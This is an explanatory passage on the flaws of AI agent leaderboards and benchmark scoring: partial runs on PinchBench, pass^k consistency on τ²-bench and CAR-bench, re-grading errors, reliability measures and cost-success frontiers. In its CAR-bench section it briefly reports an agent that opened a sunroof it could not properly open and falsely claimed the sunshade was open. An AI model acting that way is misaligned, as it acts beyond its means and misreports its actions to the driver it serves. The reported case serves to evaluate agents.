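A user reported the problem with unequal runs in issue 53 of the project's GitHub repository. The leaderboard ranked agents by their average score over the tasks they had completed, however few. In the user's example, Agent A runs one task, scores 100% and ranks first. Agent B runs nine tasks, all graded by scripts, and ranks second with 95.1%. Agent C runs all 23 tasks and ranks third with 94.8%.

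The cause is the command that PinchBench's instructions give for the overall score, which adds up the task scores in a results file and divides by the number of tasks in that file. Tasks missing from the file don't affect the score. Users could also easily produce short runs without meaning to cheat. PinchBench's original instructions let them run all the tasks, only the script-graded ones, or any list they chose, and the software uploaded registered users' results unless they opted out.

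The user suggested weighting each score by the share of tasks completed, requiring a minimum number of tasks, keeping separate leaderboards for runs of different sizes, or at least showing how many tasks each run had completed.

The first remedy multiplies the average by n/N, where n is the number of tasks run and N is the number in the benchmark. That is the same as giving every missing task a zero. One can also make the opposite assumption and give every missing task full marks. The two results are the lowest and highest scores the agent could have had on the full benchmark:

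| Agent | Tasks run | Average over tasks run | Missing tasks score 0% | Missing tasks score 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% | 4.3% | 100% |
| B | 9 | 95.1% | 37.2% | 98.1% |
| C | 23 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Counting missing tasks as failures puts C far ahead and removes any reason to skip hard tasks. But 37.2% is a poor estimate of B's ability. An agent that averaged 40% across all 23 tasks would now outrank B, although it would have done much worse on the nine tasks both attempted, unless those were the ones it did well on.

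The range describes the results more fairly. C's 94.8% falls inside the ranges of both A and B, so we can't tell from the scores which agent is best. B would match C if it averaged 94.6% on the 14 tasks it skipped, slightly below its average on the nine it ran. The user who reported the fault thought this unlikely, because full marks are harder to get on creative tasks judged by a model. That seems plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the three averages.

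They don't even show which agent did better on the nine tasks that B and C both ran. C lost the equivalent of about 1.2 tasks over the whole benchmark, so its score on the shared nine could be anywhere from 86.7%, if it lost all of that there, to 100%, if it lost none. B's 95.1% falls within that range. Someone with the task-by-task results could compare the two directly, without any assumption about missing tasks.

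Ranges are less useful for ranking agents with similar scores. A range is as wide as the share of tasks missing, so on a benchmark of 148 tasks, two missing tasks create a range of 1.4 points, which is wider than many of the gaps between adjacent agents on the leaderboard.

Requiring full coverage avoids all these assumptions but excludes people who can't or won't run every task. For PinchBench this drawback looks modest, since a full run of the second version costs roughly $10 to $30 in model usage, according to an estimate in the Chinese notes. It would therefore be reasonable to rank only complete runs and list the partial ones separately with their ranges. The choice would be harder for a benchmark whose runs cost thousands of dollars.

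Full coverage also needs a policy on runs that break for reasons outside the agent's control. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes checking that every trial is complete before scoring, because dropped connections can lower a score without anyone noticing. Agents also have to be tested under the same conditions. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the benchmark's maintainers asked the makers of its top agent, OB-1, to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 returned to first place after its makers did so.

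### What version 2.0 changed

When Kilo released version 2.0 in May 2026, it called the old scoring "gameable" in *PinchBench 2.0 is here* and repeated the example of one task at 100% beating 23 tasks at 94.8%. The new leaderboard normalises runs by task count "so comprehensive runs are rewarded, not penalized". Kilo doesn't give the formula. The obvious reading is that scores are multiplied by n/N, but a milder penalty would also fit the description.

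The benchmark grew from 23 tasks to 148, with many more on data files and server logs. Kilo fixed or removed tasks that almost no model could do. It also fixed an error where the grader sometimes started before the record of a run was complete, which produced wrong scores without warning. A new option runs only a core subset of the tasks. Kilo doesn't explain how the normalisation handles a core run, which could include every core task and still cover only part of the benchmark.

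Version 2.0 also reports how much a model's score varies between runs and how often it succeeds on the first try. Kilo says, for example, that a model scoring 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.05 is more useful than one scoring 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.25. That preference is sensible for an agent that works unattended.

The variation also affects the ranking, because the leaderboard had been sorting models by their best run. In the May 2026 top ten recorded in the Chinese notes, Claude Haiku 4.5 came second with a best score of 90.3%, although its average of 64.8% was the lowest of the ten. MiMo-V2.5 had the highest average, 88.7%, and shared third place. Ranking by best run favors models with more runs. It also made the fault in issue 53 worse, since a perfect score is much easier to get on one task than on 23.

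Even two complete runs may not be comparable. Version 2.0 uses Claude Haiku as its default judge, but *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a report on a small model, describes running the benchmark with Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge and a limit of three hours per task.

### A ranking after the repair

In June 2026, *Best Models for OpenClaw* ranked models by their average score, using only official runs, which the PinchBench team carries out. Claude Opus 4.8 Fast came first with 93.5%, Qwen3.7 Max second with 92.5% and Kimi K2.6 third with 91.0%. Kimi K2.6 was also named the fastest model and the best value, at one cent a run.

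Kimi K2.6's average time was 1 minute 19 seconds, while the two models above it took 153 and 200 minutes. If these times cover all 23 tasks that Kilo's ranking mentions, Kimi K2.6 averaged 3.4 seconds per task, even though the tasks include writing a blog post and doing market research. If they are times per task, as the "fastest" award implies, the top model averaged two and a half hours per task. Neither figure is believable. Kimi K2.6's average most likely came from runs of one or a few tasks, but Kilo lists no task counts, so readers can't confirm this.

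Of the other models in the top twenty, ten took 7 to 26 minutes and nine took 150 to 282. Version 2.0 has more than six times as many tasks as the first version, so the ranking probably mixes results from both. Eight of the top nine models are in the slower group. They are mostly newer and may well be better, but comparing an average over 148 tasks with an average over 23 different tasks doesn't establish that.

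Short runs distort value rankings even more than success rankings. Suppose a model runs n of the N = 23 tasks, with an average score of m and a cost of c dollars per task. If the value view divides the average score by the cost of the run, it gives m/(n·c), and a one-task run appears to be 23 times better value than a full run by the same model. If the view first multiplies the score by n/N, it gives (m·n/N)/(n·c) = m/(N·c). The number of tasks run then cancels out, and only the choice of easy or cheap tasks can still distort the order. Whether Kimi K2.6 deserves its award could depend on which formula Kilo uses.

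Kilo's award for the most consistent model has a related weakness, because it tends to favour models that Kilo has tested less. The award goes to the model with the smallest gap between its best and average scores, which was Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a gap of 0.7 points. A model with a single run has a gap of zero, and extra runs can raise its best score but never lower it.

### Missing runs elsewhere

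PinchBench is unusual mainly because someone noticed the problem and the developers responded. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 public code repositories that compute scores for agents or use them in training. They included only projects that were actively maintained, produced a number a paper might cite, and did the averaging in their own code. They examined one April 2026 version of each project to see how it handled crashes, unreadable answers, failed graders and similar events.

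None of the 50 listed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score, though nine logged failures elsewhere. When a task crashes in WebArena, the web benchmark from the previous section, the code logs the crash, moves on, and divides the total score by the number of tasks that received a score. The same division caused issue 53.

Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category, not at random, so the result doesn't give the rate for agent software in general. They also read the code but did not count lost runs. A project whose code drops failures will still publish a correct score if nothing fails. The audit shows that readers usually can't tell whether any runs failed and were dropped.

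The effect of leaving out tasks with no submission could be measured in one case. Two agents on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent and Agentless, used the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if those tasks count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are left out.

Counting a missing result as a failure is easier to defend for SWE-agent than for Agent B on PinchBench. SWE-agent was supposed to attempt all 500 tasks, and a user who gives it a bug and gets no patch still has the bug. Agent B never received the other 14 tasks. A leaderboard that records why each result is missing can treat these cases differently, and can separate both from runs that finished but were never graded.

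Masters and colleagues propose publishing this information in a "rollout card". A rollout is the full record of one run, and the card contains these records, the rule that turns them into a score, and a list of what the score leaves out. Agent A's card would have listed 22 tasks. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that developers could still choose the most flattering measure, but others could use the card to calculate a different one.

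Masters and colleagues tested how much that can matter by rescoring archived results, changing only the scoring rule. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, one kind of grader checks the final state of the database and another checks which tools the agent used. Switching between them moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HumanEval and GPQA, where a model writes one short program or answers one question, changing the rule moved scores by at most one point. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are old models, and Masters and colleagues deliberately picked benchmarks with at least two public scoring rules.

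## τ²-bench: success per task and success per attempt

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench test AI agents on customer service. The agent talks with a simulated customer, uses the company's software to look things up and make changes, and must follow a written policy. A programmer can run a coding agent several times and keep whichever patch works, but a customer usually gets one conversation. Yao and colleagues, who released τ-bench in 2024, therefore measured how often an agent succeeds every time as well as how often it succeeds on average.

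### A customer with hidden instructions

A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. Given these instructions and the shop's policy, the only right outcome, however the conversation goes, is that the agent returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and tells her both amounts.

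τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added telecom support, where the customer has tools too. The agent can turn on roaming in the company's records, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the simulated phone. The grader then checks the final state, for example whether the phone has service. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 telecom tasks by combining small faults, and chose 114 of them for the benchmark.

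The simulated customer also makes mistakes. Barres and colleagues found a 16% error rate for the telecom customer, including 6% critical errors. The retail customer from τ-bench had a 40% error rate, including 12% critical errors. These errors affect pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, more than the average success rate. If each critical error caused a failure, a perfect agent would succeed in 94% of telecom conversations but have a pass^4 of 78%.

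### Two agents with the same attempt success

Suppose that agent X solves half of a benchmark's tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, while agent Y has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a success rate per attempt of 0.5, so a leaderboard that reports only that rate ranks them equally.

With four attempts per task, X gets 0.5 on both pass@4 and pass^4, because extra attempts never change its results. Y has a 0.5⁴, or 1/16, chance of failing all four attempts, so its pass@4 is 0.94. It has the same chance of succeeding on all four, so its pass^4 is 0.06.

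A leaderboard has to estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. For pass^k, the formula in the first section gives the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k instead would overstate pass^k. With four attempts per task, an agent like Y will succeed three times out of four on some tasks by luck. The estimate for each of those tasks would be 0.75⁴, or 0.32, although the true chance is 0.06. Averaged over many tasks, this method would put Y's pass^4 at 0.17. The formula gives 1 for the one task in 16 where all four attempts succeed and 0 for the others, which averages to the correct 0.06.

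### Which agent is better for what

Y is the better choice when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. Rerunning X solves no additional tasks, but a programmer with good tests can run Y four times on each task and keep an attempt that passes, which solves 94% of the tasks.

X is easier to use when nobody checks the results. A company can find out which requests X fails and send them to human staff, while Y might fail on any request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument, using the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical attempts and refuses it in the other two. Giving different answers to customers in the same situation could damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims.

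However, each customer has one conversation, and X and Y both help half of them, so pass^4 doesn't measure the share of customers who get help. If a failed conversation does no harm and customers can call back, Y is better, because its customers need two calls on average, while half of X's never get help. The argument for pass^k is strongest when failures are hard to undo, such as a wrongly cancelled flight, or when unequal treatment is itself a problem.

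A composite of task success and attempt success hides these differences. The invented formula in the first section gave task success a weight of 0.4 and attempt success a weight of 0.3. The table applies those two terms to X, Y and another invented agent, W, which always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest:

| Measure, with four attempts per task | X | Y | W |
|---|---|---|---|
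| Task success (pass@4) | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Attempt success | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pass^4 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 × task success + 0.3 × attempt success | 0.35 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Y ties with W, although W succeeds 50% more often and is far more consistent. Task success counts a task solved once in four attempts the same as one solved all four times, so it favours an agent whose successes are spread thinly over many tasks. Replacing task success with pass^4 would leave W at 0.525 and reduce Y to 0.175, below X. Either formula can suit some readers, but they can tell which agent suits their needs only if the leaderboard also publishes the separate columns.

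### What the public records show

Real agents fall between always solving the same tasks and having the same chance of success on every task. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, but its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task eight times in a row, was just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been 61% if it had always solved the same 61% of tasks, and about 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task.

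In 2026, Huang found a similar mixture in the public τ²-bench records. Four agents had comparable results in retail, airline and telecom, and their pass@4 was 17.7 to 20.4 points above their pass@1. The extra attempts would add nothing to the score of an agent like X and 44 points to that of an agent like Y.

Since the four gains differ by at most 2.7 points, switching from pass@1 to pass@4 could only reorder agents that were already within 2.7 points of each other. Huang couldn't establish a winner in any of the six pairs, because each pair's uncertainty interval included zero or its gap was smaller than the 2 points Huang required. In the first section, the order of these same four agents changed with the price put on success, so that change also depended on small differences.

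The setup of a run can matter much more. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, by Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, describes two modes for the telecom tasks. In solo mode the agent controls everything, including the customer's phone, and in interactive mode it must guide the customer through some of the steps. The o4-mini results in the first section, from 42% to 99%, came from four telecom settings, and the lowest matches the figure that Barres and colleagues reported for the standard interactive mode. A leaderboard that mixed these settings could therefore rank a weak agent far above a strong one.

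Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau2-bench*, a collection of recorded trials, marks the retail, airline and telecom data as saturated, which usually means that the best agents have little room left to improve. Pass^k can still separate these agents. Suppose one agent has a 95% chance of success on every task and another has a 98% chance. Both have a pass@4 of practically 100%, but their pass^8 scores are 66% and 85%. Mistakes by the grader or the simulated customer would also lower pass^8, so a benchmark used this way needs to have fewer of them.

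τ-Knowledge, a newer benchmark in the τ-bench family, is harder. Barres (2026) reported in May that the best score had risen from 25.5% to 37.4% since March. Both figures are pass^1, which is the same as attempt success, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in consistency.

### Grading the same runs again

A benchmark's maintainers sometimes correct its grader after agents have been tested. τ²-bench has a command that re-grades old runs by replaying their saved actions in the current version of the software and checking the result. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu (2026) used this command to re-grade public files under four versions of the grader, without rerunning the agents.

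Release 1.0.1 corrected the banking tasks, which changed the leaderboard. The maintainers warned that scores from before and after the correction were not comparable, and published both. Across 17 submissions, the correction reversed only 4 of the 136 pairwise orders, but it moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. In the runs that Liu re-graded, no pass became a failure, as one would expect if the old grader had been too strict. Before the correction, a buyer who looked only at the top five would have missed Gemini 3 Flash because of a grading error.

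The airline tasks changed with less warning. Release 1.0.0 revised the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, and the release notes listed the revisions but included no statement that they affected comparability. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs, 77 results changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The agents' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places. A leaderboard or paper could therefore mislead readers if it compares one agent's re-graded score with another's original score.

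A far larger error affected telecom runs made in solo mode. The re-grading command detects solo mode by checking for one agent name, but four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name. The command treated them as interactive runs and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, so every replayed action on the customer's phone failed. Since release 1.0.1, the command has printed a warning for each failed call and continued instead of stopping, so it still produced scores. These scores were 59 to 82 points too low, and one fell from 0.99 to 0.17.

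Liu identified the cause by re-grading another file as a control. That file was recorded with the agent name that the command recognises, and re-grading reproduced its original score. The original scores of the four affected files are still on record, so the error misleads only people who re-grade those files or rely on someone else's re-grading.

As of November 3, 2026, the maintainers had made the banking correction. Release 2.0.0 also keeps results from the 1.x and 2.0 versions on separate leaderboard tabs and warns against comparing them. A volunteer had written a fix for the misread setting, but the maintainers hadn't adopted it or replied to Liu's report. The same volunteer had proposed that the command count the calls that turn out differently in the replay and, optionally, stop when there are too many. Counting failed calls would help with other errors too, because it would make a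 score of 0.17 look suspicious.

### Princeton's reliability dashboard

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy (their term for the share of attempts that succeed). Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* applies their method to 15 agents, with models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent attempts every task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The airline part of τ-bench was cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the other 24 contained errors.

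The dashboard has twelve measures in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar resources.
- Predictability covers whether an agent's confidence in its answers matches its results. The agent rates its confidence after each task, and the score is one minus the average squared difference between that rating and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure).
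- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules with how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because, if it were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score highly.

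For a task with a success rate of p over the five runs, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². Over many runs, agent X would score 1 and agent Y would score 0. With only five runs, an agent like Y would average 0.2, because fair coin tosses often come out uneven. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five counted the same as two. Four successes now score 0.36 and two score 0.04.

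The main finding is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The overall scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, and accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%.

Part of that contrast comes from the scale. Most agents score above 0.9 on robustness, so that third of the overall score has little room to rise. An agent that always fails also gets full marks for consistent outcomes, which raises the scores of weak agents. The least accurate of the 15 has the fifth-highest outcome consistency. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence, because it comes from comparing new models with older ones on the same scale.

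### Whether the reliability score has the usual weaknesses

Adding a very bad agent can't change the order of the others under the reliability score, because none of the score's measures depends on which other agents are listed. The score therefore avoids the fault illustrated by agent Z in the first section.

The equal weights are misleading, however. The effective weight of a column, as defined in the first section, is its share of the variation in the final score. For the dashboard's 15 agents, the published columns give the following:

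| Group | Stated weight | Lowest to highest score | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.33 | 0.69–0.84 | 0.16 |
| Predictability | 0.33 | 0.43–0.84 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.33 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.14 |

The overall order mostly reflects predictability, because agents differ much more on it than on the other two. The top agent trails the runner-up on consistency, robustness and accuracy, and leads only because of its predictability score. Sorting by consistency is therefore more useful for someone who mainly wants to get the same result twice.

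Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability and 0.92 with the overall score. This may be partly because newer models are both more accurate and more predictable. The way predictability is scored also contributes, because an agent that is usually confident loses points whenever it fails, and weak agents fail more often.

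The aggregate score still ranks some agents very differently than accuracy does. The most accurate agent comes third, and one with an accuracy of 27.6% ranks above one with 52.8%, almost entirely because of robustness. The less accurate agent keeps a larger share of its accuracy under difficult conditions, but that accuracy was low to begin with. Few buyers would choose it for its robustness, so the score is only useful next to the accuracy column. Rabanser and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual measures that matter for their use and not to rely on the aggregate alone.

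### CAR-bench: ranking by pass^3

A leaderboard can also make consistency its main measure. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests voice assistants for cars on 254 tasks, with three attempts each, and ranks them by pass^3. Of the tasks, 100 are ordinary requests, 98 are impossible because a tool or some information is missing, and 56 are ambiguous. In one impossible task, the driver asks the agent to open the sunroof. The sunshade has to be opened first, and the agent has no tool for that. It should say so, but one agent opened the sunroof anyway and claimed that the sunshade was open too.

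The formula in *TRACE* (2026), a paper about an agent tested on CAR-bench, shows that the average gives each kind of task equal weight. Because there are fewer ambiguous tasks than ordinary ones, each ambiguous task counts nearly 1.8 times as much as an ordinary one.

As of June 2026, the best three models by pass^3 compared as follows. The pass@3 averages come from the published results for each kind of task:

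| Model | Pass^3 | Attempt success | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 67% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 65% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 68% | 79% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads on pass^3, GPT-5.2 leads on attempt success, and both GPT models are ahead of Claude on pass@3. Gaps of one or two points on 254 tasks are probably too small to trust, so it is safer to say that Claude loses its lead on the other measures than that it falls behind. Its pass^3 lead comes from the ordinary and ambiguous tasks. On the impossible tasks, its pass^3 is 48%, compared with 60% for GPT-5, which matters to a carmaker worried about assistants that make false claims.

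Readers of the leaderboard could easily confuse these measures. The explanatory note on CAR-bench defines Pass^1 as solving a task in at least one trial, which is pass@3 when there are three trials, but the figures in the column are success per attempt.

CAR-bench's organisers also ran a competition in July 2026 that ranked teams by pass^3 on hidden tasks. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes an entry that turns the written policy into rules a program can check, then tests each action the model proposes before carrying it out. Compared with the organisers' baseline on 30 tasks with three attempts each, the entry solved four more tasks at least once, raising pass@3 from 66.7% to 80.0%, but only one more every time, raising pass^3 from 50.0% to 53.3%.

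Bouchekir and colleagues explain that their checks remove errors from individual attempts but don't make the attempts more alike, because the model writes a different draft each time and the rules don't cover every task. Their entry finished between ninth and eleventh of 21. It used more than four times as many tokens per attempt as the baseline, which the ranking by pass^3 doesn't take into account.

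## HAL and the Open Agent Leaderboard: success and cost in separate columns

A developer can often raise an agent's success rate by spending more on each task. The agent can produce several answers, check them and submit the best one, and a leaderboard will count this as a single attempt.

### Buying success with repeated calls

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested how much repeated calls to a model can achieve on their own. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they compared three elaborate agents with very simple ones. Of the elaborate agents, LDB debugs its code step by step, LATS searches among alternative solutions, and Reflexion writes down what went wrong before trying again. The simple agents use the example tests in each problem's description to decide whether to try again. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops once the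 code passes those tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the output more random on later tries. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The version published in 2025 gives these averages over five runs:

| Agent | Problems solved | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
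| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems. LDB cost 2.6 times as much as warming and came first by a tenth of a point, far less than the variation between runs. Kapoor and colleagues argue that even researchers who don't care about money should control for cost, because otherwise they can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or from more tries.

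Retrying works so well here because the agent can use the example tests to detect when it has failed. With that signal, there is no obvious limit to how far extra spending can raise the success rate. The rate for AlphaCode, an older model for programming contests, rose from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and to over 30% with a million. HumanEval is also an easy benchmark, and elaborate designs may be worth their cost on harder tasks. The published version also reports that o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o with retries even after accounting for the computing each used.

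Buyers need the cost in dollars, but an agent's cost on a benchmark can differ from its cost in use. NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model has to read the book only once. On that benchmark, looking up relevant passages costs half as much as giving the model the whole book. But people usually ask one question at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues found that looking up passages then costs less than a twentieth as much as giving it the whole book, with about equal accuracy.

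### HAL's cost and accuracy frontier

The same group later built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, which shows success and cost side by side. For its launch, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. HAL's software logs the tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) in every call to a model and multiplies them by the provider's price. In September 2025, a million output tokens cost $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the runs that tested it, so spending more did not reliably help.

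For each benchmark, HAL marks the agents on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline Leaderboard* had 26 entries in March 2026, and only three were on the frontier. o4-mini with high reasoning effort solved 56% of the 50 tasks for $11.36, DeepSeek V3 solved 44% for $5.43, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 28% for $0.31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved 56% but cost $42.11, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% for $180.49.

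HAL is now more useful as a record of how cost and success relate than as a guide for choosing an agent. As of November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* had 26,597 runs, but the team had stopped adding new models and was working on the reliability measures described in the previous section. It had also declared one of the nine benchmarks, CORE-Bench, solved. Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code scored 77.8% on it for $87.16, and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. The best result with HAL's original scaffold for that benchmark was 51.1%, from Claude Opus 4.1, for $412.42. The newer agent scored higher and cost less, so readers can choose between the two without deciding how much a higher score is worth.

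### Working out an exchange rate

The Open Agent Leaderboard tests combinations of agent software and model on six benchmarks and publishes the average success rate and cost per task. Its top five in May 2026 included several agents, none of which beat another on both success and cost. The last three columns of the table show their scores, calculated as success minus λ times cost, with λ in percentage points per dollar.

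| Agent and model | Success | Cost per task | λ = 1 | λ = 1.4 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo, Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | 64.5 | 61.0 | 55.9 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 50.9 |
| Smolagent, Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | 61.6 | 59.9 | 57.2 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | 61.3 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| ReAct + Shortlisting, Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | 58.2 | 56.7 | 54.4 |

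OpenAI Solo scores 11 points higher than the Gemini agent and costs $7.88 more, so they tie when λ is 11 / 7.88, or about 1.4 points per dollar. OpenAI Solo ranks first at any lower λ and the Gemini agent at any higher one. Unlike the min-max formula in the first section, this score depends only on each agent's own results, so adding a very expensive agent to the table would not change which of these two is ahead.

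Few buyers know how many points of success a dollar is worth to them, but they may know what a failure costs. Suppose a person has to finish each task that the agent fails, at a cost of h dollars. If the agent's success rate is p and its cost per task is c, the average cost of getting a task done is

c + (1 − p)·h

The agent with the lowest total also has the highest p − c/h, so λ is 1/h. The switch at 1.4 points per dollar corresponds to an h of about $72. A company that pays more than that to have someone finish a failed task should choose OpenAI Solo, and one that pays less should choose the Gemini agent. This assumes that someone notices the failures and that the failures do no other damage.

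The right h also depends on the kind of work. Three of the leaderboard's six benchmarks cover customer service, and the others cover software repair, web research and everyday apps. An engineer's time on a failed bug fix could easily cost more than $72, while a call about a changed flight probably costs less. The leaderboard publishes results for each benchmark, so a buyer interested in one kind of work should base the calculation on the results for the relevant benchmarks.

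Huang found the switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o4-mini on τ²-bench at 5.14 points per dollar, which corresponds to an h of about $19. A company with an h of $40 would therefore choose the more successful agent in Huang's comparison but the cheaper one on the Open Agent Leaderboard, because an extra success costs less on τ²-bench. Huang's figure covers only the agent's own model calls.

### On the frontier but never first

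The Claude Opus version of ReAct + Shortlisting is the only dominated agent of the five. The Gemini version has the same success rate at a lower cost. Smolagent is on the frontier of these five, since every agent with a higher success rate costs more. But it doesn't rank first at any λ, because it beats the Gemini agent only if λ is below 1.07 (4 / 3.73) and beats OpenAI Solo only if λ is above 1.69 (7 / 4.15).

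The reason is easier to see on a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and success on the vertical axis. At Smolagent's cost of $4.39, a straight line from the Gemini agent to OpenAI Solo is at 67.2%, above Smolagent's 66%. A buyer can reach any point on that line by splitting tasks at random between the two agents. Sending 47% of tasks to OpenAI Solo and the rest to the Gemini agent costs $4.39 per task on average and solves 67.2%. This mixture solves more than Smolagent at the same cost, so it scores higher at any λ. Its score always falls between the scores of its two agents, so at least one of them also beats Smolagent. Claude Code is also undominated, and it is even further below the line, by more than five points.

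Kapoor and colleagues drew their HumanEval frontier with straight lines because randomly splitting the problems between two agents gives a cost and accuracy between theirs. Calling GPT-4 once per problem falls below this frontier. It solves 89.6% of the problems for $1.93, while using warming on about three quarters of them and escalation on the rest would solve 91.2% for the same cost.

Smolagent can still be the right choice for someone who can't use a mixture. If a company wants to install only one system and can spend at most $5 per task, Smolagent has the highest success rate within that budget. A fixed λ can't represent such a limit because it gives every dollar the same value.

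The published percentages are rounded, so the switch at 1.4 points per dollar is approximate. The true gap between OpenAI Solo and the Gemini agent could be anything from 10 to 12 points, which puts the switch between about 1.3 and 1.5 points per dollar, or between $66 and $79 for h. Smolagent stays below the line even with the most favourable rounding, but only by 0.2 points, so a slightly different sample of tasks could put it above.

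As of August 27, 2026, the Open Agent Leaderboard results file had last changed on May 18, so the table appears to be current as of late August. But Huang's September paper gives the top agent a success rate of 78.4%, not 73%. The leaderboard's data description mentions both a benchmark score and a percentage of successful runs, so the two figures may come from different columns. Anyone repeating the calculation would need to take both agents' success rates from the same column.

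### How certain a frontier is

A frontier is drawn as if every difference in success were real, however small. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) rebuilt the frontiers of seven HAL benchmarks from individual task records and compared each agent on a frontier with the next more expensive one. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the data were not enough to show that the more expensive agent was better.

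In a typical case from HAL's smaller version of SWE-bench Verified, the leader cost $170.78 to run on 48 shared tasks, and an agent that cost $34.16 solved seven fewer. If that difference is real, each extra bug fix costs about $20, which most software companies would gladly pay. But the difference could be due to chance, in which case they would be paying five times as much without getting better results.

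Small benchmarks can't settle such questions. McNemar's test compares two agents on the tasks that only one of them solves. If there are five such tasks and one agent solves them all, the difference isn't significant, because equally good agents would produce a split that uneven with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. With six tasks the probability falls to 3%, so on a 48-task benchmark no gap smaller than six tasks, or 12.5 points, can be significant. In practice each agent solves some tasks that the other fails, and Srinivasan and Menzies estimate that a benchmark of this size will usually detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. They also warn against treating agents as equal when the gap between them isn't significant, because most of the comparisons can't rule out a difference of more than 10 points.

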